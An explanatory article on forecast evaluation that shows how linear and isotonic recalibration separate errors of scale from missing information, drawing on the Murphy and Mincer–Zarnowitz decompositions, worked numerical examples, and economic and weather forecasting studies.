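# Calibration and information in forecasts: using linear recalibration to separate errors of scale from missing signal

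## Two ways a forecast can be wrong

Forecast evaluation compares predictions with what later happened. Each case, such as a day of weather, a quarter of inflation or a question put to a language model, pairs a forecast with an outcome. The forecasts can be wrong in two ways. They may be on the wrong scale, for instance too high throughout or too extreme at both ends, or they may fail to rise and fall with the outcomes. A forecaster can have either fault without the other, and the average error alone is not enough to tell which fault is present.

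Linear recalibration is the usual way to separate the two kinds of error. It replaces each forecast f with a + b·f, using the values of a and b that bring the new forecasts as close as possible to the recorded outcomes. This removes the error of scale, and most of what follows is about the error that remains.

### Forecasts, outcomes and losses

Here f is a forecast and y is the outcome it is meant to predict. The outcome may be a quantity, such as a temperature, or an event. For an event, y = 1 if it happens and y = 0 if it does not, and f is a probability.

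The squared error of a forecast f for an outcome y is (y − f)². Squaring makes one miss of 10 count as much as a hundred misses of 1. The average squared error over n cases is (1/n) Σ (yᵢ − fᵢ)². If every case must get the same forecast, the mean of the outcomes minimises this average. For forecasts of the probability of an event, the average squared error is called the Brier score.

The conditional mean, E[y | f = x], is the average outcome among the cases that received the forecast x. Suppose a forecaster gave a 70% chance of rain on fifty days and it rained on twenty of them. The conditional mean at 0.7 is then 0.4.

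A forecaster is calibrated if E[y | f = x] = x for every value x that she uses. For example, it rains on 70% of the days when she forecasts a 70% chance of rain. Calibration is stricter than global balance, which *Decomposing Probabilistic Scores* (Charpentier and Fernandes Machado, 2026) defines as a mean forecast equal to the mean outcome. A forecaster with global balance may still be wrong at every value she states.

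Information, or discrimination, is how well the forecasts separate cases with high outcomes from cases with low ones, regardless of the forecasts' scale. For events, one common measure is the AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen event received a higher probability than a randomly chosen non-event. It is the area under the ROC curve, which plots the hit rate against the false alarm rate. Dimitriadis, Gneiting and colleagues (2023) point out in *Evaluating Probabilistic Classifiers* that this curve stays the same under any strictly increasing change of the forecast values, so it does not measure calibration.

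### Rain on alternate days

*Calibeating* (Foster and Hart, 2022) compares two forecasters in a place where it rains on every odd day and never on even days. The first, here called Ada, forecasts a 100% chance of rain on odd days and 0% on even days. The second, Ben, forecasts 50% every day.

Ada and Ben are both calibrated. It always rains when Ada says 100% and never when she says 0%. Ben says 50% every day, and it rains on half the days. But Ada's Brier score is 0, while Ben misses by 0.5 every day and scores 0.25. Only Ada's forecasts help someone decide whether to carry an umbrella.

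Another forecaster, Cleo, says 60% on odd days and 40% on even days. She misses by 0.4 every day and scores 0.16. Her average forecast of 50% matches the share of rainy days, but she is not calibrated, because it rains every time she says 60%. Her forecasts still separate rainy days from dry ones as perfectly as Ada's do. The straight line −2 + 5f turns her 60% into 100% and her 40% into 0%, which are Ada's forecasts. No formula can do this for Ben, because he gives the same number every day and any formula would turn it into another single number.

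Foster and Hart describe this as the difference between sorting and labelling. A forecaster sorts days into bins, one for each value she uses, and puts a label on each bin. Each of Cleo's two bins holds only wet days or only dry days, but the labels are wrong. Ben has one bin that mixes wet and dry days, and 50% is already the best label for it. Relabelling doesn't change which days are in each bin, so it can't bring the score below the level set by the variation within the bins.

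Calibration alone is also surprisingly easy to achieve. Foster and Vohra proved in 1998 that a forecaster who knows no meteorology can follow a procedure that guarantees calibration in the long run, whatever the weather does. Foster and Hart would therefore test experts by the Brier score, which penalizes both faults, rather than by calibration alone.

### The three parts of a loss

To put numbers on the two faults one needs three average losses: that of the forecasts as stated, that of the recalibrated forecasts, and that of the best constant forecast. Their differences give the parts of the identity

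loss = MCB − DSC + UNC.

Miscalibration (MCB) is the stated loss minus the recalibrated loss, which is the extra loss from forecasting on the wrong scale. Discrimination (DSC) is the loss of the best constant forecast minus the recalibrated loss. It measures how much the forecasts, once on the right scale, improve on giving the same number every time. Uncertainty (UNC) is the loss of the best constant forecast. Under squared error, it is the variance of the outcomes, which no forecaster can change. The stated loss equals MCB − DSC + UNC, with DSC subtracted because information lowers the loss.

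| Forecaster | Says on wet / dry days | Loss | MCB | DSC | UNC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ada | 100% / 0% | 0 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Ben | 50% / 50% | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Cleo | 60% / 40% | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

Cleo's whole loss is miscalibration, and her DSC equals Ada's. Ben has nothing to correct and nothing to offer.

Siegert's *Simplifying and generalising Murphy's Brier score decomposition* shows that the identity only adds and subtracts the same terms, so it holds for any loss and any choice of recalibration. The interpretation of the terms depends on that choice. Dimitriadis and Puke (2026), in *Statistical Inference for Score Decompositions*, recalibrate with a straight line fitted by minimising the same loss that they decompose. Neither MCB nor DSC can then be negative on the data used for the fit, because the original forecast (a = 0, b = 1) and the constant forecast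 (b = 0) are both lines, and the best line cannot do worse than either. Gneiting and Resin (2022), in *Regression Diagnostics meets Forecast Evaluation*, instead define the recalibrated forecast as the conditional mean, which may follow a curve. The two definitions agree whenever the conditional means lie on a line, as they do for any calibrated forecast.

Real forecasts mix the two faults. *Evaluating probabilistic classifiers* (Dimitriadis, Gneiting and Jordan, 2020) decomposes the Brier scores of day-ahead rain forecasts for Niamey, Niger, over 86 days of the 2016 rainy season. The 52-member ensemble of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts scored 0.266, worse than the 0.244 that a constant forecast equal to the share of rainy days would have scored. But the ensemble did contain information. Its miscalibration (MCB) was 0.066 and its discrimination (DSC) was 0.044, so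 recalibration lowers its score to 0.200. This also puts it ahead of two rivals that had better raw scores (0.234 and 0.232) but lower DSC (0.032 and 0.030). A purely statistical forecast did best both before and after recalibration, with a raw score of 0.206 and a DSC of 0.056. The paper recalibrated with a non-decreasing step function instead of a line, and fitted and scored it on the same 86 days, which makes all the recalibrated scores look better than they should.

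### Where the idea came from, and its many names

The distinction comes from both economics and meteorology. In *The Evaluation of Economic Forecasts* (1969), Mincer and Zarnowitz built on work by the economist Henri Theil and regressed realised values on forecasts. They called a forecast unbiased if its mean matched the mean outcome, and efficient if the regression slope was one, so that the size of the forecast did not help predict the error. They also treated the fitted line as a way to correct the forecast.

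In meteorology, Sanders divided the Brier score into two parts in 1963. *A New Vector Partition of the Probability Score* (Murphy, 1973) divided it into the three parts that forecasters still use, which are uncertainty, reliability and resolution. To calculate the last two, forecasters group the cases by stated probability and find how often the event occurred in each group. Reliability is the average squared gap between these frequencies and the stated probabilities. Resolution is the average squared gap between these frequencies and the overall frequency.

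Psychologists took up Murphy's split within a few years, but statisticians and econometricians mostly did not, according to Pohle (2020), in *The Murphy Decomposition and the Calibration-Resolution Principle*. Bröcker (2008), in *Reliability, Sufficiency, and the Decomposition of Proper Scores*, extended the split to every proper score, meaning every score on which a forecaster does best, in expectation, by stating what she believes. He also showed that being better informed, in a precise sense, improves the resolution term. Pohle then covered forecasts of all types, from single numbers to whole distributions, and described good forecasting as aiming for both high information content and few systematic mistakes. Gneiting and Resin set the decomposition in a general theory of calibration for real-valued outcomes. Dimitriadis and Puke recalibrate forecasts with the Mincer–Zarnowitz regression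 of 1969 and add tests of whether two forecasters differ in calibration or in discrimination.

This history has left several vocabularies for the same two properties.

| Field | Calibration | Information |
|---|---|---|
| Statistics | calibration, auto-calibration | discrimination |
| Meteorology | reliability | resolution |
| Economics | unbiasedness and efficiency, rationality, optimality | no settled name |
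| Finance | the property that backtests check | no settled name |
| Machine learning | calibration | refinement, sharpness |

Some of these terms are easy to misread. Murphy's reliability term is a penalty, so a perfectly reliable forecaster has a reliability of zero. Refinement error is also a penalty. *Rethinking Early Stopping* (Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues, 2025) characterises it as the loss that remains after the best possible post-processing, which makes it UNC − DSC. High resolution therefore corresponds to low refinement error, and both are desirable. "Rational" can mean more than calibrated. In the economist J. F. Muth's sense, which Mincer and Zarnowitz cite, a rational forecast is unbiased and efficient and also uses all available information. Ben is calibrated but not rational in this sense, because he doesn't use yesterday's weather, which was available to him.

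### What a user can repair

Someone who has to act on forecasts needs to handle the two faults differently. In a guide to checking weather forecasts, Zhu and Ebert state as a general principle that statistical correction can always enforce reliability but cannot improve resolution.

If a forecaster has underestimated year after year, Mincer and Zarnowitz add her average past error to her next forecast. If she has guessed too low when values were high and too high when they were low, they raise her high forecasts and lower her low ones. Both corrections require only her past forecasts and the outcomes. Mincer and Zarnowitz state that they are assuming the process that generates the outcomes and the forecaster's method both stay basically the same. If Cleo began to say 60% only when she was in real doubt, the old correction would make her forecasts worse.

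Missing information has to come from outside the forecasts, and where to look depends on why it is missing. Charpentier and Fernandes Machado give an example with two equally common kinds of case, one with a 90% chance of the event and the other with a 10% chance. A model that gives every case a probability of one half is perfectly calibrated and has an expected Brier score of 0.25. Of that, 0.16 comes from ignoring the kind of case, and a new model that used the same data better could remove it. The other 0.09 would remain even if the kind were known, and only richer or better data could reduce it. This split cannot be calculated from the forecasts and outcomes alone, because a model that always forecasts one half would have the same record whether or not better use of the data could improve it.

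Pohle found a nearly pure case of missing information in the US Survey of Professional Forecasters, which collects predictions of inflation and growth. The average forecasts showed no sign of miscalibration, so rescaling could improve them little. But forecasts for the next quarter were much less accurate than forecasts for the current one, and Pohle used the decomposition to attribute the drop to a loss of resolution. The forecasts still clearly beat autoregressive models, which extrapolate a series from its own past, and Pohle takes this as a hint that the forecasting problem is inherently hard.

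## Splitting squared error with one regression

For numerical forecasts under squared error, one least-squares regression is enough to compute MCB, DSC and UNC. It also splits MCB into two parts, one for forecasts being too high or too low on average and one for forecasts varying too much or too little around their average. The calculation uses only the means and standard deviations of the forecasts and outcomes, and the correlation between them.

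### The procedure

1. Pair every forecast with its outcome.
2. Regress the outcomes on the forecasts, which means finding the a and b that make the average of (y − a − b·f)² as small as possible.
3. Compare a with 0 and b with 1, the values for a calibrated forecast.
4. Compute the mean squared error (MSE) of the forecasts f, and then that of the corrected forecasts a + b·f.

Write f̄ and ȳ for the two means, s_f and s_y for the two standard deviations, and r for the correlation. The least-squares solution is

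b = r·s_y/s_f and a = ȳ − b·f̄.

Pairing takes more care than the other steps, at least in economics. Statistical offices revise their figures for years, so the series a forecaster tried to predict may differ from the one in today's database. *Evaluating Forecasts*, a set of lecture slides from the University of Wisconsin, lists this as a major difficulty. Mincer and Zarnowitz used the first annual estimate of each variable as the outcome. Seong and Lee (2025), in *Are the Bank of Korea's Inflation Forecasts Biased Toward the Target?*, mostly used final estimates for GDP growth, and rounded their outcomes to one decimal place because the bank rounds its forecasts. Either choice is defensible, but it affects a, b and the MSE, so two forecasters are comparable only if they are scored against the same version of the outcomes.

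Seong and Lee also ran a separate regression for each forecast horizon. The bank forecasts the same half-year several times as that period approaches, and an error in one forecast tends to recur in the next. Pooling the forecasts would therefore overstate the amount of independent data.

### Deriving the three terms

The average of any squared quantity is the square of its mean plus its variance. For the forecast error y − f, this gives

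MSE = (f̄ − ȳ)² + Var(y − f).

Now let v = y − a − b·f be the part of the outcome that the regression line misses. Least squares makes v uncorrelated with f, since otherwise a different slope would fit better. Substituting y = a + b·f + v into the error gives y − f = a − (1 − b)·f + v. The constant a does not affect the variance, and f and v are uncorrelated, so

Var(y − f) = (1 − b)²·Var(f) + Var(v).

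To find Var(v), apply the same reasoning to the outcome itself: Var(y) = b²·Var(f) + Var(v). Because b = r·s_y/s_f, the product b²·Var(f) equals r²·Var(y), which leaves Var(v) = (1 − r²)·Var(y). Putting the pieces together,

MSE = (f̄ − ȳ)² + (1 − b)²·Var(f) + (1 − r²)·Var(y).

Mincer and Zarnowitz derived this formula in 1969 and called its terms the mean, slope and residual components. These are the squared bias, the error from forecasts having the wrong spread, and the error that no linear adjustment of the forecasts can remove.

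Since b·s_f = r·s_y, the error from wrong spread can also be written as (s_f − r·s_y)². It is zero when the standard deviation of the forecasts is r times that of the outcomes. So a calibrated forecaster with imperfect information must make forecasts that vary less than the outcomes do. If the forecasts vary as much as the outcomes, b equals r, which is less than 1, and the forecasts vary too much.

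The three terms map directly onto the decomposition used so far:

- MCB is the bias term plus the wrong-spread term.
- UNC is Var(y).
- DSC is r²·Var(y).
- The recalibrated error is UNC − DSC, or (1 − r²)·Var(y).

Gneiting and Resin likewise divide MCB into an unconditional part and a conditional part. Under squared error, the unconditional part is the squared bias. Their conditional part, however, also includes any error that a curved correction would remove.

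The formula is an arithmetic identity that holds whenever forecasts and outcomes both vary and the variances are averages over n cases. It holds even if the true relation between forecasts and outcomes isn't linear or the errors aren't normally distributed. Many programs divide by n − 1 instead of n, and with ten or eleven cases the sum of the terms then differs noticeably from the MSE.

### Two forecasters worked through

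Suppose the outcomes have mean 5 and standard deviation 4, so that always forecasting 5 has an MSE of 16. Forecaster A is well informed but excitable. Her forecasts have mean 8 and standard deviation 8, and their correlation with the outcomes is 0.8. Forecaster B knows less and is careful. His forecasts have mean 5, standard deviation 2 and correlation 0.5. (Neither has anything to do with Ada and Ben.)

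| | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Slope b | 0.8 · 4/8 = 0.4 | 0.5 · 4/2 = 1 |
| Intercept a | 5 − 0.4 · 8 = 1.8 | 5 − 1 · 5 = 0 |
| Bias, squared | (8 − 5)² = 9 | 0 |
| Wrong spread | 0.6² · 64 = 23.04 | 0 |
| Recalibrated error | 0.36 · 16 = 5.76 | 0.75 · 16 = 12 |
| MSE as stated | 37.8 | 12 |
| MCB | 32.04 | 0 |
| DSC | 10.24 | 4 |
| UNC | 16 | 16 |

Before correction, A's forecasts have more than twice the MSE of a constant forecast. After correction, their MSE is 5.76, the lowest of the three, compared with 12 for B and 16 for the constant. The regression doesn't improve B's forecasts because his fitted line is already y = f.

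Mincer and Zarnowitz describe the correction as two movements on a plot of outcomes against forecasts. A parallel shift removes the bias. For A, this means subtracting 3 from every forecast, which lowers her MSE from 37.8 to 28.8, still higher than the constant forecast's. Someone who stopped there would conclude that her forecasts were of little use. A rotation about the point of means then corrects the spread by shrinking each forecast's distance from the mean to 0.4 of what it was, which lowers the MSE to 5.76.

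Gneiting and Resin often prefer to report the square root of MCB, which is in the units of the outcome. For A, it is about 5.7. Under squared error, this is the root-mean-square difference between her stated forecasts and the recalibrated ones.

The same forecaster can make different kinds of error for different variables. Mincer and Zarnowitz examined business forecasts of the US economy from 1953 to 1963. In one set, labelled E, the forecasts of annual consumption averaged 288 billion dollars, while the true average was 296 billion. Bias made up 76% of their MSE and wrong spread another 12%, so a line fitted to those eleven years would have removed almost nine-tenths of the error. For set E's forecasts of industrial production, the residual made up 95% of the MSE, so a fitted line could have removed only 5%.

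### What the reverse regression gets wrong

Linear recalibration regresses the outcomes on the forecasts. Reversing the two variables changes the slope and intercept. Piñeiro, Perelman and colleagues (2008), in *How to evaluate models*, found no consensus among researchers about which variable belongs on which axis. They note that some think the choice makes no difference, probably because r² is the same either way.

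The reverse slope is r·s_f/s_y. For B it is 0.5 · 2/4 = 0.25. A reader who compared this with 1 would conclude that B's forecasts vary much too little, and would multiply their deviations from the mean by 4. That would raise their standard deviation to 8 and their MSE to 48, four times its original value. For A the reverse slope is 1.6, which correctly suggests that her forecasts vary too much. But using it to correct them means multiplying her deviations by 1/1.6 = 0.625 instead of 0.4, which leaves an MSE of 9 instead of 5.76.

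Inverting the slope of the reverse regression gives b/r², so the mistake is worst for forecasts with little information. Calibrated forecasts have a reverse slope of r², which is below 1 unless the forecasts are perfect.

Pauwels, Guyot and Walker (2019), in *Evaluating model results in scatter plots*, defend the reverse regression, of simulations on observations. They simulated four months of flow in the river Zwalm in Belgium with a deliberately poor model, which underestimated the peaks and tended to overestimate the low flows. Regressing simulations on observations showed these errors clearly. Regressing observations on simulations gave a line close to y = f, which they argue makes the model look better than it is. They also object to Piñeiro and colleagues' evidence for regressing observations on simulations, because it came from artificial data in which the "model results" were themselves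 a fitted regression line, so an intercept of 0 and a slope of 1 were guaranteed.

The river example does not settle the matter, though the objection to the artificial data is fair, because the two regressions measure different things. The reverse regression shows that on days when the river ran high, the simulated flow was too low on average. This happens to every calibrated forecaster who lacks full information. Someone deciding whether to issue a flood warning knows the simulated flow but not the real one, and needs to know what flow to expect given the simulation. If the line of observations on simulations is already close to y = f, raising the high simulations would increase the squared error. Mincer and Zarnowitz used forecasts as the predictors because forecasts are available before the outcomes. The reverse regression is still useful to someone who wants a simulation that reproduces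 the full range of real floods, which is a different aim from a low squared error.

### Reading the slope

A slope below 1 means that the forecasts vary too much for the information they contain. When A raises her forecast by 10, the outcome rises by only 4 on average. Mincer and Zarnowitz found slopes below 1 in eight of nine sets of forecasts of annual changes in output, consumption, investment and industrial production. In six of the nine, the predicted changes varied more than the actual changes, whereas a calibrated forecaster's would have varied less. Mincer and Zarnowitz warn that errors in the forecasters' figures for the current year, from which the change was measured, lower these slopes, so overreaction may not fully explain them.

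The exception was a set of industrial production forecasts with a slope of 1.3. A slope above 1 means that the forecasts vary too little for the information they contain. These predicted changes had a standard deviation of 5.0 index points and a correlation of about 0.75 with the actual changes, which had a standard deviation of 8.6. With that correlation, the forecasts should have had a standard deviation of about 6.5 points. Cleo's forecasts, with a slope of 5, were a more extreme case.

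Because b = r·s_y/s_f, a slope near 0 can mean either that the forecasts contain almost no linear information (r is near 0) or that they vary far more than the outcomes. For example, forecasts stated in percent for outcomes recorded as fractions will give a slope of 0.01 even if every forecast is exactly right. The correlation distinguishes the two cases. If it is also near 0, the corrected forecast is nearly constant and DSC is close to 0.

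With a negative slope, high forecasts go with low outcomes. Such forecasts still have a positive DSC, since r² is positive whatever the sign of r, and Dimitriadis and Puke note that a forecast which reacts to a real signal in the wrong direction counts as discriminating. Linear recalibration reverses the forecast's direction, which should require a reason to think the forecaster has it backwards and more than a handful of cases. Seong and Lee estimated a slope of −0.27 for the Bank of Korea's inflation forecasts three quarters ahead, in periods when inflation was above the bank's target, but they had only ten such forecasts, far too few to justify reversing them.

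The error from a wrong slope depends on the spread of the forecasts as well as on the slope. Set G of the forecasts of US gross national product had a slope of 0.925, close to the ideal of 1, but wrong spread made up 55% of its MSE. Output grew strongly over those eleven years, so the forecasts had a standard deviation of 82 billion dollars. 7.5% of that is about 6 billion, compared with a root mean squared error of 7.9 billion.

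### Reading the intercept with the slope

The intercept is the expected outcome when the forecast is zero. It equals the average error only when the slope is 1. A's forecasts are 3 too high on average, but her intercept is +1.8, which would mean they were 1.8 too low if the slope were 1. Set G's forecasts were 1.8 billion dollars too high on average, but its intercept was 32.5 billion. None of these forecasts of national product was near zero, so the intercept is an extrapolation far outside the data.

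A more useful number is the forecast that the correction leaves unchanged. Setting a + b·f equal to f gives f = a/(1 − b), which for A is 1.8/0.6 = 3. The correction lowers her forecasts above 3 and raises those below it, so 16 becomes 8.2 and 0 becomes 1.8.

The fitted line always passes through the point of means, so when the forecasts lie well above zero, a steeper line must have a lower intercept. Errors in the two estimates therefore offset each other, and each coefficient looks uncertain by itself even where the data determine the line's height quite precisely. Judging a and b separately can mislead, and Seong and Lee's results contain a clear example.

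For GDP growth three quarters ahead, they had 24 forecasts and estimated a = 0.46 with a standard error of 0.97, and b = 0.69 with a standard error of 0.29. Neither estimate differs significantly from its ideal value. But a joint test decisively rejects a = 0 and b = 1, because the bank was too optimistic by half a percentage point on average, with a standard error of only 0.13. Their figures imply an average forecast of about 3.1%, where the line gives 2.6%.

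The joint test may not reject calibration even when the slope is about two standard errors below 1. For inflation three quarters ahead, the slope was 0.63 with a standard error of 0.18, and the joint test gave p = 0.13.

Regressing y on f − f̄ instead of f avoids the problem. The slope stays the same, and the intercept becomes the mean outcome, which one can compare directly with the mean forecast.

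### The Mincer–Zarnowitz test

The joint test of a = 0 and b = 1 is the Mincer–Zarnowitz test. *Evaluating Forecasts* derives it from the idea that the errors of a good forecast should be unpredictable from anything known when it was made, including the forecast itself. So a regression of the error y − f on f should have an intercept and slope both equal to 0. Adding f to both sides gives a regression of y on f with intercept 0 and slope 1.

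If the errors are independent and equally variable, the test statistic is

F = ((n − 2)/2) · MCB/(recalibrated error),

which one compares with the F distribution with 2 and n − 2 degrees of freedom. The test therefore asks whether the improvement from recalibration is large relative to the error that remains, given the number of cases. Mincer and Zarnowitz recommend separate tests of the average error and the slope only after the joint test has rejected.

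Forecasts made several periods ahead violate the assumption that errors are independent. A shock to the economy today affects the errors of all the forecasts already made for the coming quarters, so even the best possible forecaster's errors are correlated across nearby quarters. Seong and Lee handled this with Newey-West standard errors, which allow for correlation over time, and a chi-squared version of the joint test.

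Forecasts can be right on average and still fail the joint test of a = 0 and b = 1. Holden and Peel (1990), in *On Testing for Unbiasedness and Efficiency of Forecasts*, showed that a = 0 and b = 1 is sufficient for a zero average error but not necessary. The line only has to cross y = f at the mean forecast, which happens when a = (1 − b)·f̄. The Bank of Korea's inflation forecasts four quarters ahead come close to meeting this condition. They averaged 2.46%, and outcomes averaged only 0.13 percentage points higher, a gap that chance could easily explain. But the slope was 0.42, and the joint test rejected clearly. Above-average forecasts tended to be too high, and below-average forecasts too low.

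People most often overread a failure to reject, which may only reflect a shortage of data. Set E's forecasts of spending on plant and equipment covered ten years and had a slope of 0.605. Bias and wrong spread together made up 48% of the MSE. The formula above gives F ≈ 3.7, in line with the value Mincer and Zarnowitz report, which is significant at the 10% level but below the 5% threshold of 4.46. So a forecaster could pass a conventional test even though a straight line fitted to those data would have removed nearly half of her squared error. The Bank of Korea's slope of 0.63, which also passed, came from 25 cases. Sampling error in a and b also inflates the apparent gain from recalibration, so some of the gain in such small samples is luck.

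The test also uses no predictor except the forecast. Seong and Lee split the inflation forecasts by whether inflation was above or below the bank's target when the bank made them. Three quarters ahead, the forecasts were too high when inflation was below target and too low when it was above, as if pulled towards the target. These errors partly cancelled in the full sample, so the ordinary test missed them. The joint test with separate lines for the two states rejected strongly, though each line was fitted to 15 cases or fewer. Anyone using the bank's forecasts would have known which state the economy was in.

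Passing the test does not show that the forecasts contain much information, since even Ben was calibrated. In a simulation by Dimitriadis and Puke, the outcome depends equally on two signals plus noise. A forecaster who sees only one signal but weights it correctly has an MCB of exactly 0, but her DSC is half that of a forecaster who uses both.

They found the same pattern in real financial data when they compared two models that forecast the next day's variance of returns on S&P 500 futures, from 2008 to the start of 2022. A GARCH model, which uses only daily returns, passed the calibration test with a p-value of 0.99. The HAR model, which also uses price movements within the day, failed with a p-value of 0.001. Yet HAR had the lower average loss, 1.78 against 2.52. (The loss was QLIKE, a standard choice for variances, instead of squared error.) HAR's MCB was only 0.03, while its advantage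 in DSC was 0.78. With more than 3,600 days of data, the test could detect HAR's slight miscalibration, but it doesn't measure DSC, so choosing the model with the higher p-value would have meant choosing the one with the larger loss.

### A squared correlation is a score after recalibration

Many studies summarise forecasts by their correlation with the outcomes, or by its square. The derivation above shows what this measures. Since the recalibrated error is (1 − r²)·Var(y),

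r² = 1 − (recalibrated error)/Var(y) = DSC/UNC.

r² is the share of the outcomes' variance that the forecasts would account for if each forecast f were replaced with a + b·f, using the a and b that best fit those same data. It therefore describes the recalibrated forecasts rather than the ones actually issued.

The skill score, 1 − MSE/Var(y), is the corresponding figure for the forecasts as stated. It equals (DSC − MCB)/UNC, and hydrologists call it the Nash–Sutcliffe efficiency. For B, r² and the skill score are both 0.25. For A, r² is 0.64 and the skill score is 1 − 37.8/16 = −1.36. Here r² describes how useful A's forecasts could be to someone able to correct them, and the skill score describes how useful they are to someone who takes them at face value.

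The two formulas are easy to confuse because they give the same value in ordinary regression. Fitted values from a least-squares regression with an intercept have a = 0 and b = 1 on the data used for the fit, so their MCB is 0 and the formulas agree. The formulas can give different values when the forecasts come from another source, such as a survey, a central bank or a model fitted to earlier data. Software that reports "R²" may then be computing either one. The WWRP/WGNE Joint Working Group on Forecast Verification Research, which advises on checking weather forecasts, treats association (what a correlation measures) as a separate attribute from accuracy and from bias.

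A high r² can also reflect variation in the outcomes more than the forecaster's skill. Mincer and Zarnowitz scored the set G forecasts of national product both as levels and as changes from the year before. The root mean squared error was 7.9 billion dollars in both cases, but r² was 0.995 for levels and 0.778 for changes. The r² for levels was higher because the level of a growing economy varies far more over eleven years than its annual change does, and almost any forecast would follow that trend. They concluded that r² is not a generally useful measure of accuracy.

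R² is more useful alongside the skill score, because the difference between them is MCB/UNC, the mean squared error due to miscalibration relative to the outcomes' variance. For A the difference is 0.64 − (−1.36) = 2.00, so her miscalibration alone adds twice the mean squared error of a calibrated forecast with no information.

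## What the recalibrated error is a lower bound on

The recalibrated error is the lowest error that any straight-line correction of the forecasts could have achieved on the data at hand. A curved correction of the same forecasts can achieve a lower error, and so can a forecaster who knows more.

### The exact claim

Let â and b̂ be the intercept and slope from regressing n outcomes on their forecasts. Then, for every choice of a and b,

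(1/n) Σ (yᵢ − a − b·fᵢ)² ≥ (1/n) Σ (yᵢ − â − b̂·fᵢ)².

The proof takes two lines:

1. Write y − a − b·f = v + d, where v = y − â − b̂·f is the residual and d = (â − a) + (b̂ − b)·f.
2. Least squares makes v average zero and uncorrelated with f, so the average of v·d is zero and the average of (v + d)² is that of v² plus that of d².

Using other coefficients raises the error by the average of d². If someone corrected forecaster A with 1 + 0.5f instead of 1.8 + 0.4f, d would be 0.8 − 0.1f. Its mean square is 0.64, so her error would be 6.40 instead of 5.76.

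The recalibrated error is a lower bound on the error of the forecasts as stated, of every constant forecast, and of every shifted or rescaled version of the forecasts, whether a and b come from theory, guesswork or last year's data. The bound holds only for squared error on the cases used to fit the line, and only when one line is applied to all of them. Seong and Lee's separate lines for inflation above and below target can give a lower error.

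Trimming the fitted line to the range 0 to 1 can also bring the error below the recalibrated error. When the outcomes are 0 or 1, the line may give some cases a "probability" above 1 or below 0. Moving those values to 1 or 0 always lowers the squared error, but the trimmed line no longer has the form a + b·f, so the bound doesn't apply to it.

### Four errors in order

The rest of the picture is clearest for population errors, meaning averages over the process that generates the cases, with no luck from a finite sample. Let X be all the information available when the forecast was made, including f itself. There are four errors to compare:

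| Forecast used | Error |
|---|---|
| The raw forecast | E(y − f)² |
| The best straight-line correction, L = a + b·f | E(y − L)² |
| The best correction of any shape, C = E[y given f] | E(y − C)² |
| The best forecast from all available information, Q = E[y given X] | E(y − Q)² |

Each error is at most the one above it, because each row allows everything the row above allowed and more. That C is the best correction of any shape is a result in Sun, Song and Hero (2023), in *Minimum-Risk Recalibration of Classifiers*, who define an optimal recalibration as one that equals this conditional mean. The gaps between rows are mean squared distances, and they add up:

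E(y − f)² = E(f − L)² + E(L − C)² + E(C − Q)² + E(y − Q)².

The first term on the right is the miscalibration that a straight line removes, the second is the miscalibration that remains because the true relation is curved, and the third is the error due to information missing from the forecast. The linear figure is therefore the lowest error that any straight-line recalibration can reach, and the errors in the last two rows cannot exceed it. Those two errors can be low even when the linear figure is high.

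The gap due to curvature is often small. Dimitriadis and colleagues simulated forecasts f spread evenly between 0 and 1 for events that happen with probability √f, so events forecast at 25% happen 50% of the time and those forecast at 81% happen 90% of the time. The population error for this set-up works out to 0.200 for the raw forecasts, 0.169 for the best line (0.27 + 0.8f) and 0.167 for the best curve. The line removes 93% of the error that the best curve removes. But it does badly for very low forecasts, changing a forecast of 1% to 27% when the event happens 10% of the time.

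### A forecast that determines the outcome but has zero correlation with it

Suppose f is −1, 0 or 1 with equal chance, and y = f², so f determines y exactly. Both f and f·y = f³ have mean 0, so the correlation between f and y is 0. The best line is flat at the mean outcome, 2/3, and its error is the variance of y, 2/3 − 4/9 = 2/9. The best curve, f², has an error of 0.

DSC is 0 with a linear fit but 2/9, all of UNC, with the conditional mean. A linear DSC of zero therefore shows only that the forecasts contain no information that a straight line can use.

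A monotone correction, meaning one that never falls or never rises as f increases, can remove at most a quarter of the 2/9 error. The average outcomes at f = −1, 0 and 1 are 1, 0 and 1. A correction that never falls cannot give f = 0 a lower value than f = −1, so the best one gives ½ to both and 1 to f = 1. Its error is (¼ + ¼ + 0)/3 = 1/6. By symmetry, the best correction that never rises has the same error.

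Such a relation is unlikely when someone issued f as a forecast of y. It is more likely when f is a forecast of something else, such as a temperature forecast used to predict electricity demand, since demand rises in both cold and heat. Dimitriadis and colleagues consider it natural to assume that average outcomes do not fall as forecasts rise, and note that practitioners routinely dismiss as artefacts any estimates that do fall.

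### Isotonic regression, step by step

Isotonic regression is the main alternative to the straight line. It finds the correction with the smallest average squared error among all those that never fall as the forecast rises, without assuming any other shape. The usual method is the pool-adjacent-violators algorithm, which *Calibration of medical diagnostic classifier scores to the probability of disease* describes for outcomes coded 0 or 1:

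1. Sort the cases from the lowest forecast to the highest.
2. Put each case in its own group, with its outcome as the fitted value.
3. Find the first group whose value is higher than that of the next group. Merge the two, and give all their cases the average outcome of the merged group.
4. Repeat step 3 until the values never fall.

For example, take six forecasts of an event:

| | | | | | | |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
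| Forecast | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.9 |
| Outcome | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| After the first merge | 0 | ½ | ½ | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| After the second merge | 0 | ⅓ | ⅓ | ⅓ | 1 | 1 |

The first merge creates a new violation, because ½ is above the 0 that follows it, and the second merge removes that violation. Together the merges lower the Brier score from 0.187 to 0.111. The best line for these cases is 0.02 + 0.95f, which leaves the score at 0.187 to three decimals.

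The result is always a set of steps. Each step is a bin of forecasts, and its height is how often the event occurred in that bin. For the rain forecasts at Niamey, Dimitriadis and colleagues found that recalibration moved every European Centre forecast between 17% and 38% to 12.5%, and those between 40% and 81% to 48%. Because the heights are observed frequencies, the corrected forecasts have zero calibration error on the data used to fit them, as *Classifier Calibration with ROC-Regularized Isotonic Regression* (2023) proves.

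The isotonic error is also a lower bound, for the wider family of non-decreasing corrections. Gneiting and Resin report a theorem that no correction in this family has a lower average loss on the fitted data than isotonic regression. The theorem covers every loss suited to the quantity being forecast, so for probabilities the same isotonic fit minimises both the Brier score and the logarithmic score. The family includes every line with a slope of zero or more, but no line with a negative slope. If a forecaster ranks cases in exactly the wrong order, a line with a negative slope can reverse her ranking, while isotonic regression gives every case the same forecast.

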